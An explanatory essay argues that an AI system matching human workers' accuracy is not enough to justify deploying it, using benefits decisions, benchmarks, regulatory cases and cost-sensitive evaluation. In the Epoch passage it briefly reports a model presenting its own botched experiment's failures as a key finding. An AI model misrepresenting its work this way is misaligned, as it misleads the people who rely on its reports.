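# Why accuracy equal to human workers' is not a sufficient test for deploying AI

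## What matched accuracy means and why buyers rely on it

Government offices, insurers and companies increasingly give AI systems work that trained staff used to do, such as reading forms and checking who is eligible for a benefit. Vendors and buyers often justify the change by citing accuracy, the share of cases in which a decision or output agrees with the answer taken as correct. An AI system has matched accuracy, also called accuracy parity, when it is right in the same share of cases as the workers it would replace. Many people regard that as sufficient grounds for deployment. Matched accuracy is a reasonable place to start, but it only compares how often errors occur, and the harm they do also depends on other factors.

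A benefits office might decide 100,000 claims a year, of which its workers get 5,000, or 5%, wrong. A vendor then offers the office an AI system that is also wrong on 5%. The workers' error rate is the human baseline, the measured performance against which the office judges the system. Both error rates combine wrongful denials, which refuse people benefits they are entitled to, with wrongful payments, which grant benefits to people who are not entitled to them.

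Counting errors requires a ground truth, the answer taken as correct. In public benefits, evaluators usually establish it by redoing a sample of cases more carefully. For US unemployment insurance, the Department of Labor samples the claims that each state has refused, at least 150 a year for each of three categories of denial. Its investigators start from the case file but also hold new interviews and collect new data. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, reports that between 9% and 19% of denials over ten years were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to benefits on the law and the facts. Some of those denials began with incomplete wage records from an employer. A person or machine that read such a file perfectly would still refuse the claim, and an evaluation that took the file as its ground truth would mark the refusal correct.

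Sometimes the ground truth is itself a human judgement. The UK government built a tool called Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations into themes, and ran it on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes the tool as at least as accurate and reliable as humans, based on a comparison with two groups of experts. Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Those percentages are not really comparable, because it is easier to agree with either of two groups than with one in particular. The announcement also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of right labels found, and these make a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79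 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. So Consult matched the experts in the sense that it differed from each group no more than the groups differed from each other.

### The argument for accepting the system

The argument for buying the benefits office's system starts from the fact that people also make mistakes. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that public administration should ask whether human or digital algorithms work better, not whether either is perfect. By "human algorithms" they mean both the brain and the procedures groups use to make decisions. Their shorter essay in The Regulatory Review, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), lists ways these fail, including fatigue, memory lapses, racial and gender bias, and groupthink. Official figures support their basic point. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment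 Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts overpayments at 12.65% of unemployment benefit outlays in the 2025 reporting year, or about $4.6 billion. If the system and the office's workers both have a 5% error rate, rejecting the system does not appear to prevent any mistakes.

The legal scholar Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, turns this into a test. A program and, say, ten average performers in a field do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which came from the program. If the program does at least as well as the average performer, Volokh considers it an adequate substitute, and "pretty clearly superior" if it is also cheaper. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark similarly has experts compare model outputs with professionals' work. Volokh uses average performers because they are the people an employer can hire; a firm that pays for first-rate translators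 should test against first-rate translators. Buyers tend to overlook that Volokh's panel grades whole performances, so a grader can mark down one disastrous mistake more heavily than five trivial ones, whereas an error rate counts every mistake equally.

The savings can be large. Consult took about two hours and £240 to sort the water responses, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. In PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025), a minister argues that nobody should spend time on work that AI can do "quicker and better". But the minister's department wanted more evaluation of accuracy and efficiency before a wider rollout.

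*Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster*, by Rachapudi and Knospe, two engineers at the company Promise, describes an AI agent that reviews applications for help with energy bills. A case that takes a trained reviewer five to ten minutes takes the agent under two, at a quarter of the cost, and families wait a day for approval instead of weeks. The engineers report a precision above 96%, against a human baseline closer to 90%. Both figures are the company's own, and the engineers do not define precision. In statistics, precision is the share of positive decisions that are correct. If the positive decisions here are approvals, the 96% does not count wrongful denials. The agent also passes complex and borderline cases to people, so the two percentages may cover different mixes of claims.

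Agencies have their own reasons to want such a system soon. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and SNAP, the food assistance programme, will require more frequent eligibility checks from next year, and that states are giving some of that work to AI. Staff are also scarce. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, said that cuts make it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

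Delay is in some ways the best argument of all, because it hurts even people whose claims the office eventually decides correctly. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) studied applicants for US disability insurance. The Social Security Administration assigns applicants to examiners at random, and some examiners are slower than others, so the study could separate the effect of waiting from that of having a harder case. An extra 2.1 months of initial processing lowered applicants' long-run annual earnings by $178, or 5.1%. The effect fell mainly on people who won benefits at the first attempt.

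The waits are long. NOSSCR's *Deaths While Waiting for a Disability Decision* (2025), from an association of claimants' representatives, cites an official estimate that about 30,000 people died in 2023 with a disability decision pending, though the estimate does not show that waiting caused their deaths. Pending claims have since fallen from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000 some 20 months later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). A system that decided as well as an examiner and much faster would be a real help to the people still waiting.

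The office will make 5,000 mistakes a year whether it uses the system or human workers, and the system costs less and answers sooner. The argument that the office should therefore take the system depends on the false assumption that the same number of mistakes means the same harm.

### From an error rate to lasting harm

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. An error rate supplies only the probability. For a year of decisions, with several kinds of error, some of which somebody later puts right, the whole calculation is:

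Lasting harm per year = N × Σ p_k × c_k × (1 − r_k)

N is the number of decisions, which is 100,000 in the benefits office. The letter k labels a type of error, and Σ means adding up the product for each type. For now, the two types are wrongful denial and wrongful payment, though an office could divide them further.

The rate p_k is the share of all decisions that are errors of type k. The benefits office's 5% is also a share of all claims, but the 9% to 19% in the unemployment figures is a share of denials, so the two can't be compared without knowing what share of claims the states deny.

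The cost of one error of type k, before any repair, is c_k. For a wrongful denial, it includes the missing money and the consequences, such as unpaid rent or lost access to care. A policy analyst quoted by Axios calls the effect on families "devastating". Agencies seldom measure this cost. As O'Rourke points out, the federal checks on refused unemployment claims produce an error rate but no estimate of the benefits that workers lost. A 1998 pilot study estimated the loss at over 3% of all regular state benefits paid.

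Finally, r_k is the share of that cost which somebody later repairs, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), so (1 − r_k) is the share that remains. r_k is lower than the share of wrong decisions reversed on appeal, because a reversal can come too late to undo all the harm. Autor and colleagues found that applicants to the disability programme who lose at first spend on average more than 15 further months appealing. A claimant who wins after 15 months gets the benefit, but that doesn't restore a flat they lost while waiting.

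Adding up these harms requires a common unit, so someone has to judge how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful denial. Ranking systems by accuracy alone also involves a judgement, because it treats every error as equally harmful and equally easy to repair, and that is hard to defend.

With the formula in hand it is easy to see how little matched accuracy settles. Each decision-maker's total error rate is the sum of its p_k, and matched accuracy makes those two sums equal, at 0.05. Nothing else in the formula has to agree. Write h_k for the lasting cost of one error, c_k × (1 − r_k), and suppose for simplicity that the office decides the same number of claims with either decision-maker and that each type of error has the same lasting cost whoever makes it. If the system makes more wrongful denials than the workers, it must make exactly that many fewer wrongful payments, because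 the totals match. The difference in yearly harm is then:

Harm (AI) − harm (workers) = N × (AI's wrongful-denial rate − workers' wrongful-denial rate) × (h_denial − h_payment)

This difference is zero if the two mixes of errors are the same, or if a wrongful denial and a wrongful payment do the same lasting damage. Otherwise one option is worse, and a buyer can't tell which from the accuracy figures. If all we know is that there are 5,000 errors a year, the total lasting damage could be anywhere from 5,000 times that of the less harmful error to 5,000 times that of the more harmful one. That range is very wide when one type of error does far more damage than the other.

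A person and an AI system can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton illustrates this with a dermatologist and a machine that each judge about 90% of moles correctly. A false alarm leads to a small biopsy, but a miss may lead to an early death. Real systems can make one kind of mistake much more often than the other. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 AI voice systems on calls in which only the sound of the call showed that a protective step was needed. The systems went ahead with the routine action on 41% of those calls, but took a needless protective step on only 12% of ordinary ones. The test's design explains part of this difference, because the words in the calls that needed a protective step pointed towards the unsafe action.

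Official accuracy figures can leave out a whole type of error. SNAP's payment error rate was 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, against a threshold of 6% set by Congress (USDA, 2026). To calculate it, states re-check 50,000 cases a year and USDA reviews about half of those again, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*. The method is thorough, but the rate covers only households that received benefits. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in a month, including $200,000 to ineligible households and $300,000 in excess payments to eligible ones, and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%, because underpayments and overpayments are added together. Wrongly denying a family benefits does not affect the rate. Those errors go into a separate measure, which USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* describes. The payment rate also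 omits timeliness, among other things, according to *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026) by APHSA, the association of state human services agencies.

States with a payment error rate at or above 6% will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of their benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027. Rachapudi and Knospe cite those penalties in their case for the agent. But a state could lower its payment error rate by refusing more doubtful claims. An AI system that equalled the state's workers on this rate would not have matched their accuracy in the full sense, because the rate leaves out part of the sum of the p_k.

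Matched accuracy therefore guarantees equal expected harm only if the mix of errors, the harm each error does, the number of decisions and how fully errors are repaired are also equal. Differences in these might cancel out, but a buyer would have to measure them to know. Expected harm is also an average, so it doesn't show how errors are spread over time. One decision-maker might make close to 5,000 errors every year, while another makes very few in most years and tens of thousands in a bad one. Over a long enough period their accuracy is the same, but an office with enough appeals staff for the first could not keep up with the second in a bad year.

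The objection applies in full to an AI system exactly as accurate as the workers, and it can apply to one that is more accurate. Yearly harm is the number of errors in a year multiplied by the average lasting harm per error, so a system that makes half as many errors still does more harm if its average error does more than twice as much lasting harm. Greater accuracy usually helps. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates cancer screening and finds that patients are generally better off when clinicians automatically accept the recommendations of an AI slightly more accurate than they are. It also says that where the net effect of using AI is negative, handling more cases should magnify the loss.

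People also change their behaviour around an AI system. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a theoretical model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which improving an AI can leave a firm worse off because its employees pay less attention. *Five AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them*, from the research organisation MITRE, proposes judging an AI system by its effect on people ahead of its accuracy or efficiency.

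The formula leaves out the benefits of a faster and cheaper system, which an office may fairly weigh against the harm. It might accept somewhat more lasting harm from errors to spare 100,000 claimants a long wait, and people disagree about whether stricter tests would delay useful systems for too long. But to make that trade knowingly, the office needs an estimate of the harm on each side, which it cannot get from two error rates of 5%.

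## How a claim of human-level accuracy is made and what it can prove

The benefits office's two error rates of 5% come from a test. Someone chose a task, drew a sample of claims, decided the right answer to each one, measured how workers did and picked a way of scoring both sides. Even if a vendor makes all of these choices in good faith, the office may learn little from the resulting figure about its own claims.

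### The task and the cases

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people at work on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The occupations were chosen because they pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a legal document. An expert takes about seven hours on average to complete a task.

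GDPval's tasks are much closer to a job than an exam is. But they leave out work that requires personally identifiable information, proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people, and a benefits worker's day consists largely of such work. The tasks also come with full instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse when the team cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving it to work out where the data were and what the product should look like.

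Even with the right task, the test cases can be easier than the real ones. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months of 2019 following managers at a large US hospital who were assessing five AI tools for reading medical images. All five had done well in their developers' tests, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them on its own cases. A manager called the output of a tool for outlining brain tumours "atrocious", because it included half the scalp and missed the important parts of the tumour. Its developers had worked with research-grade images, which were cleaner than the hospital's. Another tool, which estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, had previously been used only at the hospital that developed it.

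A benefits office can avoid this by drawing its test claims at random from last year's, including the badly scanned and half-completed ones. If the vendor picks the claims, or drops those the system could not read, the error rate is for easier work than the office actually has. Developers can also train models for published tests. OpenAI has released 220 of the GDPval tasks, and a model trained on similar material may do better on those tasks than on a new one.

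### The right answers and the people in the comparison

The hospital's managers first judged the tools' ground truth by the seniority of the people who produced it. The labels for a tool that sorts chest X-rays, for example, came from four radiologists with between four and 28 years of experience. For its own pilots, the hospital used its own experts, averaging two radiologists' opinions for bone age and relying on one senior neuroradiologist for brain tumours. When the managers looked at one of the neuroradiologist's outlines, they could not agree on whether it was good, because the field has several accepted ways to outline a tumour. This makes the poor pilot results harder to interpret. A tool can do badly because it is wrong, or because the hospital's experts and the developers' experts follow different conventions.

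Errors in the ground truth can also inflate a system's score. Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that diagnostic errors affect between 10% and 20% of cases. Suppose the answer key for a set of yes-or-no diagnoses is wrong in 10% of them. A flawless reader would score 90%, while a reader that had learned to repeat all of the key's mistakes would score 100%. Developers often train a tool on labels from the same kind of expert who later grades it, so the tool could plausibly learn those mistakes. Biopsies and long-term follow-up give better answers for breast cancer, but they are expensive and slow. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative result was false.

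The human baseline in the comparison can also be too weak. The developers of a mammogram tool reported that it beat radiologists by a clear margin. The hospital's managers then learned that the experts in the study had judged each mammogram without the patient's earlier images, so that they and the machine would have the same information. Radiologists routinely compare new images with old ones, and the field regards failing to do so as malpractice. A manager said the set-up was "not even close to real practice". The comparison was fair for a single image, but the human baseline was weak because the radiologists lacked images they normally use. A benefits office would make the same mistake if it tested its workers on the file alone when they normally phone the claimant about a missing document.

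A claim of human-level accuracy also depends on which people take the test. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. A model that scored 50% would be well above the non-experts and well below the experts. GDPval's human baseline is probably high, since its experts are more experienced than most staff, so a model that loses to them might still match the average employee. Many other benchmarks have no serious human baseline. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that developers often calibrate them against earlier AI systems instead of people.

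### What the score counts

The radiology tools came with an AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The bone-age tool had an AUC of 0.989. The AUC summarizes performance across every possible cut-off between normal and abnormal, but a hospital has to pick one, and two tools with the same AUC can miss different numbers of cancers at that cut-off.

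GDPval uses experts' preferences to compare models' work with professionals'. Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. They graded only the 220 released tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 study, all now out of date, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals' work.

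A model is level with the professionals when it wins as many comparisons as it loses, and because some comparisons are ties, this may not correspond to a score of 50%. A model that won a third of its comparisons, tied a third and lost a third would be level with them, but would score 67% for wins and ties together and 33% for wins alone. The public leaderboard reports both figures, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, so anyone quoting a GDPval result should specify which one it is.

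A win does not necessarily mean the work was correct, because graders also considered style and layout. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when a prompt made it check its work, mostly for formatting faults. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time, though an AI judge may make the same errors as the models it grades.

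A ranking also counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one the same way. To tell them apart, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the severity of the failures in a set of GPT-5's work that had lost. The experts rated about 3% of these failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and roughly another 26% unfit for use. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.

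The 3% is a share of GPT-5's failures, not of all its work. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and catastrophic failures made up less than 2% of everything it produced. That would still be a lot in an office with 100,000 cases. But we can't tell whether the professionals did better, because the severity ratings covered only GPT-5's work.

The study's estimates of savings show how much depends on checking. GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times faster than an expert. Somebody then has to review the product, and do the task personally if the product isn't good enough. If w is the share of products that are good enough, the expected time is:

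Time with AI = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's own time

An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. With w at 39%, the total is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. This saves roughly $55 on a task that costs $361. The calculation understates the benefit of using the model because it ignores the time supervisors spend reviewing human work, but it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be "disproportionately expensive in some domains". One extra catastrophic mistake per thousand tasks would wipe out the saving if it cost more than about $55,000.

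### Why a ranking of models does not show parity

Much of the newer evidence compares models only with each other. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs current ones on GDPval's tasks and turns blind comparisons between their products into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

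P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The firm fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 and rates the others relative to it. Based on these ratings, Claude Opus 5.5 should beat it in about 82% of comparisons. The predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them. No rating, however high, shows that a model is as good as a professional. To measure that, the firm would have to include professionals' work in the same comparisons.

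How models rank also depends on which tasks are tested. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval was wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on it. They deliberately left out government work, so a benefits office can learn little from the result.

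Epoch AI came closer to measuring parity by testing models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff checked each product against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee, and its score was the share it met. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two leading models averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this score does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to respond, so that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

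The November round is among the most recent comparisons of leading models with a human standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A buyer could learn from the index which models ranked highest, but not that even those models fell short of that standard.

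Epoch's test is limited to a few tasks at one small organisation, and its 100% mark is a standard for acceptable work rather than a measurement of what employees hand in. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task before publishing the October results, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, the remaining scores will understate how much of the work AI can take over.

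### How many cases it takes

Suppose the benefits office runs a pilot in which the system decides 500 claims and workers decide another 500, and each side gets 25 wrong. Both error rates are 5%. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences compatible with the result, is:

0 ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ ±2.7 percentage points

The system's true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 points lower than the workers' to 2.7 points higher. At the upper end, the system would make 7,700 errors a year, compared with the workers' 5,000. The vendor could truthfully report that the pilot found no significant difference, but that is weak evidence of equal accuracy. A smaller pilot would be even more likely to find no significant difference, because its interval would be wider. With 100 claims on each side, it would be about ±6 points.

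The office can compare the system and the workers more precisely with 500 claims if both decide the same ones. Suppose both are wrong on 15 claims and each alone is wrong on 10 others. The shared errors cancel out, and the interval around the difference in accuracy narrows to about ±1.8 points. That still falls well short of showing that the two are equally accurate.

A non-inferiority test suits this purpose better because the vendor must show that the system isn't much worse than the workers. Before the test, the office sets a margin, which is the largest increase in the error rate that it would accept. The office accepts the system only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin. With a margin of one point, the pilot with separate sets of claims fails because its interval reaches 2.7 points.

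Narrowing the interval to ±1 point takes about 3,650 claims on each side. Even then, a system exactly as accurate as the workers would fail half the time, because it would score slightly below them by chance in half of all pilots. For an 80% chance of passing, the office needs about 7,500 claims on each side.

The choice of margin matters as much as the number of claims. A margin of one percentage point allows up to 1,000 extra errors a year. If the office replaced its system five times and tested each new system against the previous one with the same margin, the error rate could nearly double without any system failing its test.

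Testing for rare errors takes far more cases. If severe errors, those far more harmful than average, occur in a share p of independent cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 claims, the office needs to check about 30,000 claims and find none. If it finds one, it needs to check about 47,000 claims in all, with no second severe error.

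A pilot of 500 claims with no severe error rules out only rates above 0.6%, so there could still be up to 600 severe errors a year. This assumes that the people checking the claims recognise every severe error. If they miss half, the office needs twice as many claims to rule out the same rate.

### Two claims that regulators challenged

Pieces Technologies sells AI that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. A September 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General said that at least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 (a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output). If that rate is per summary, then by the rule of three, the company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support it.

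Pieces had enough summaries to measure a severe hallucination rate as low as 1 in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* puts the total at more than 5.4 million, which would include at least 54 severe hallucinations at exactly that rate. The strength of the company's claim depends on how many of those summaries a competent person checked and what the company counted as severe. The claim also included no human baseline, so a hospital could not use it to judge whether doctors' own summaries were better or worse.

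The state alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Errors in these summaries could matter a great deal because, as WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) notes, the settlement agreement describes the products as "meant to be relied on by physicians". Under the agreement, Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company said in a press release that this was not a financial settlement, Healthcare Dive reported. It denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

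The other company, DoNotPay, compared its product directly with people. It sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which drafted demand letters and court filings. Its website displayed a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that likened the service to human lawyers. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's website open to young contributors.

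The complaint alleges that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer and never hired lawyers to check the features' quality. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault supplied only a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page demand letter. If the allegations are right, the company had no accuracy figure for most of its legal features and no human baseline to compare one with.

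DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also bars DoNotPay from advertising that a service performs like a professional unless the company has competent and reliable evidence. That evidence must come from tests that qualified people carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate. The order binds only DoNotPay, but it applies to any professional service the company might sell online, including accounting, translation and medical advice.

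## When equal error rates carry unequal costs

Suppose the benefits office runs a pilot large enough to trust, and it confirms that the workers and the AI system are each wrong on 5% of claims. The office then sorts the errors by type. Of the workers' 5,000 errors a year, 1,000 are wrongful denials and 4,000 are wrongful payments. The AI makes 4,000 wrongful denials and 1,000 wrongful payments. If a wrongful denial does $3,000 of lasting harm and a wrongful payment $500, the yearly totals are far apart:

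| | Accuracy | Wrongful denials | Wrongful payments | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 95% | 1,000 × $3,000 = $3.0 million | 4,000 × $500 = $2.0 million | $5.0 million |
| AI | 95% | 4,000 × $3,000 = $12.0 million | 1,000 × $500 = $0.5 million | $12.5 million |

The AI's average error costs $2,500, while the workers' costs $1,000. If its mix of errors stayed the same, the AI would have to be 98% accurate, making at most 2,000 errors a year, to do no more harm than workers who are 95% accurate.

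Adding up costs this way, instead of counting errors, is called cost-sensitive evaluation. The dollar amounts here are invented, but the method is well established. In *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) tested standard learning algorithms on benchmark data and raised serious concerns about using accuracy to compare them. They recommended ROC analysis, which plots the share of positive cases a system catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, at every cut-off. In the benefits office, the positive cases are the ineligible claims. A system whose curve lies above another's at every point is better whatever the errors cost, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on the costs.

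### The cost matrix

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out costs in a matrix, with a row for each possible decision and a column for each possible truth. The benefits office's matrix looks like this:

| | Claimant is eligible | Claimant is ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | $3,000 | $0 |
| Pay | $0 | $500 |

The office doesn't know which column a new claim belongs in, so it weights the costs in each row by their probabilities:

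Expected cost of decision i = Σ_j P(j) × C(i, j)

P(j) is the probability that j is the truth, given the evidence in the case, and C(i, j) is the entry in row i and column j. The best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if it is probably the wrong one. For example, a card company may be right to refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate.

In Elkan's version of that example, the costs also vary from case to case. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the company the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent transaction gains the company $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. With those figures, the company should refuse a $1,000 transaction when the probability of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 transaction only when the probability is above about 23%.

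Cost matrices are easy to fill in wrongly. A well-known German credit dataset came with a matrix that assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan points out that this is incoherent as bookkeeping, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The matrix counts a forgone profit as a loss but doesn't count an earned profit as a gain.

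The benefits office's matrix also measures each error against the right decision on the same claim, so it leaves out the gain from deciding that claim correctly. This doesn't distort a comparison between the AI and the workers if both decide the same claims, because the omitted gains are the same for both. The matrix would mislead an office that compared two years with different claimants.

### Moving the threshold

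An engineer would probably reply that the $12.5 million is no reason to reject the AI, because the office can change how it uses the system. Many such systems first estimate a probability and then compare it with a threshold. Let q be the probability that a claimant is ineligible. Denying the claim has an expected cost of (1 − q) × $3,000, and paying it has an expected cost of q × $500. Denial is the cheaper choice only if:

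q > 3,000 / (3,000 + 500) ≈ 0.86

A system built to maximize accuracy uses a threshold of 0.5 instead, which is right only when the two errors cost the same. It would deny a claim with a 70% probability of being ineligible, at an expected cost of $900. Paying the claim would be a mistake seven times out of ten but would cost only $350 on average. According to the guide to scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the library's default threshold of 0.5 is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

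Raising the threshold for denial can make the AI's errors cost less than the workers'. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 claims are ineligible and that the AI denies 23,000 claims, 4,000 of them wrongly. Suppose also that the AI gave 9,000 of the denied claims a 60% probability of being ineligible, and that its probabilities are accurate. Then 3,600 of those 9,000 claims were eligible. With the threshold at 0.86, the office pays all 9,000. Wrongful denials fall from 4,000 to 400, and wrongful payments rise from 1,000 to 6,400. The total cost of errors falls to $4.4 million, compared with $5.0 million for the workers.

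The AI's accuracy also drops, to 93.2%. An office that required matched accuracy would now reject the AI, even though it does less harm than the workers. The same office would have accepted the AI when it did two and a half times as much harm. The office could also tell workers to pay doubtful claims, but they don't usually record a probability for each claim, so their threshold is harder to move.

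Some experimental evidence supports the engineer's reply. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) trained models to predict a simulated robot's failures, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones. With one simple model, the share of high-severity failures caught rose from 85% to 98.5%, while false alarms rose from 14% to 33% of normal cases. At the same false-alarm rate, the differences between methods almost disappeared. Most of the gain came from raising the alarm more readily, which a lower threshold would also have done.

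### Net benefit

Medicine has a standard measure that builds the threshold into the score. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 because the usual statistics did not directly show whether a prediction model was of any clinical value. In terms of counts, the formula is:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

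Here n is the number of cases and p_t is the threshold probability, the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. In the benefits office, a true positive is an ineligible claim that the office denies, and a false positive is a wrongful denial. A threshold of 0.86 makes the last factor 6, so each wrongful denial cancels the value of six correct denials.

The workers correctly deny 16,000 claims and wrongly deny 1,000, for a net benefit of 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. The AI's net benefit is 0.19 − 0.24 = −0.05 at its original threshold and 0.112 at the new one. Multiplying a difference in net benefit by 100,000 claims and $500 converts it to dollars, so the gap of 0.15 between the workers and the AI at its original threshold equals the same $7.5 million as before.

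Net benefit also compares each option with doing nothing, which here means paying every claim without checking. That policy scores exactly zero. The AI at its original threshold is therefore worse than no checks at all, since paying all 20,000 ineligible claims would cost $10 million. (In reality, an office that stopped checking would soon receive more ineligible claims.)

Net benefit is also useful when other statistics disagree. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61, but its predicted probabilities were somewhat off. A doctor can't work out from these facts which model would lead to better decisions, but can by comparing the models' net benefit.

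### When a new threshold does not help

Changing the threshold prevents only the wrongful denials in which the AI had low confidence. If a document reader mistakes a monthly income for a weekly one, the AI may assign a 99% probability that an eligible claimant earns too much. No reasonable threshold would catch that error. The new threshold worked in the example because 3,600 of the 4,000 wrongful denials were low-confidence. If all 4,000 had been high-confidence, the cost would have stayed at $12.5 million.

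The probabilities also need to be right, or at least to rank cases in the right order. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a common type of model, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank cases correctly. The office could then find the best threshold by trying different values on cases where the answers are known. It would need a large set of investigated claims, including some that it had paid.

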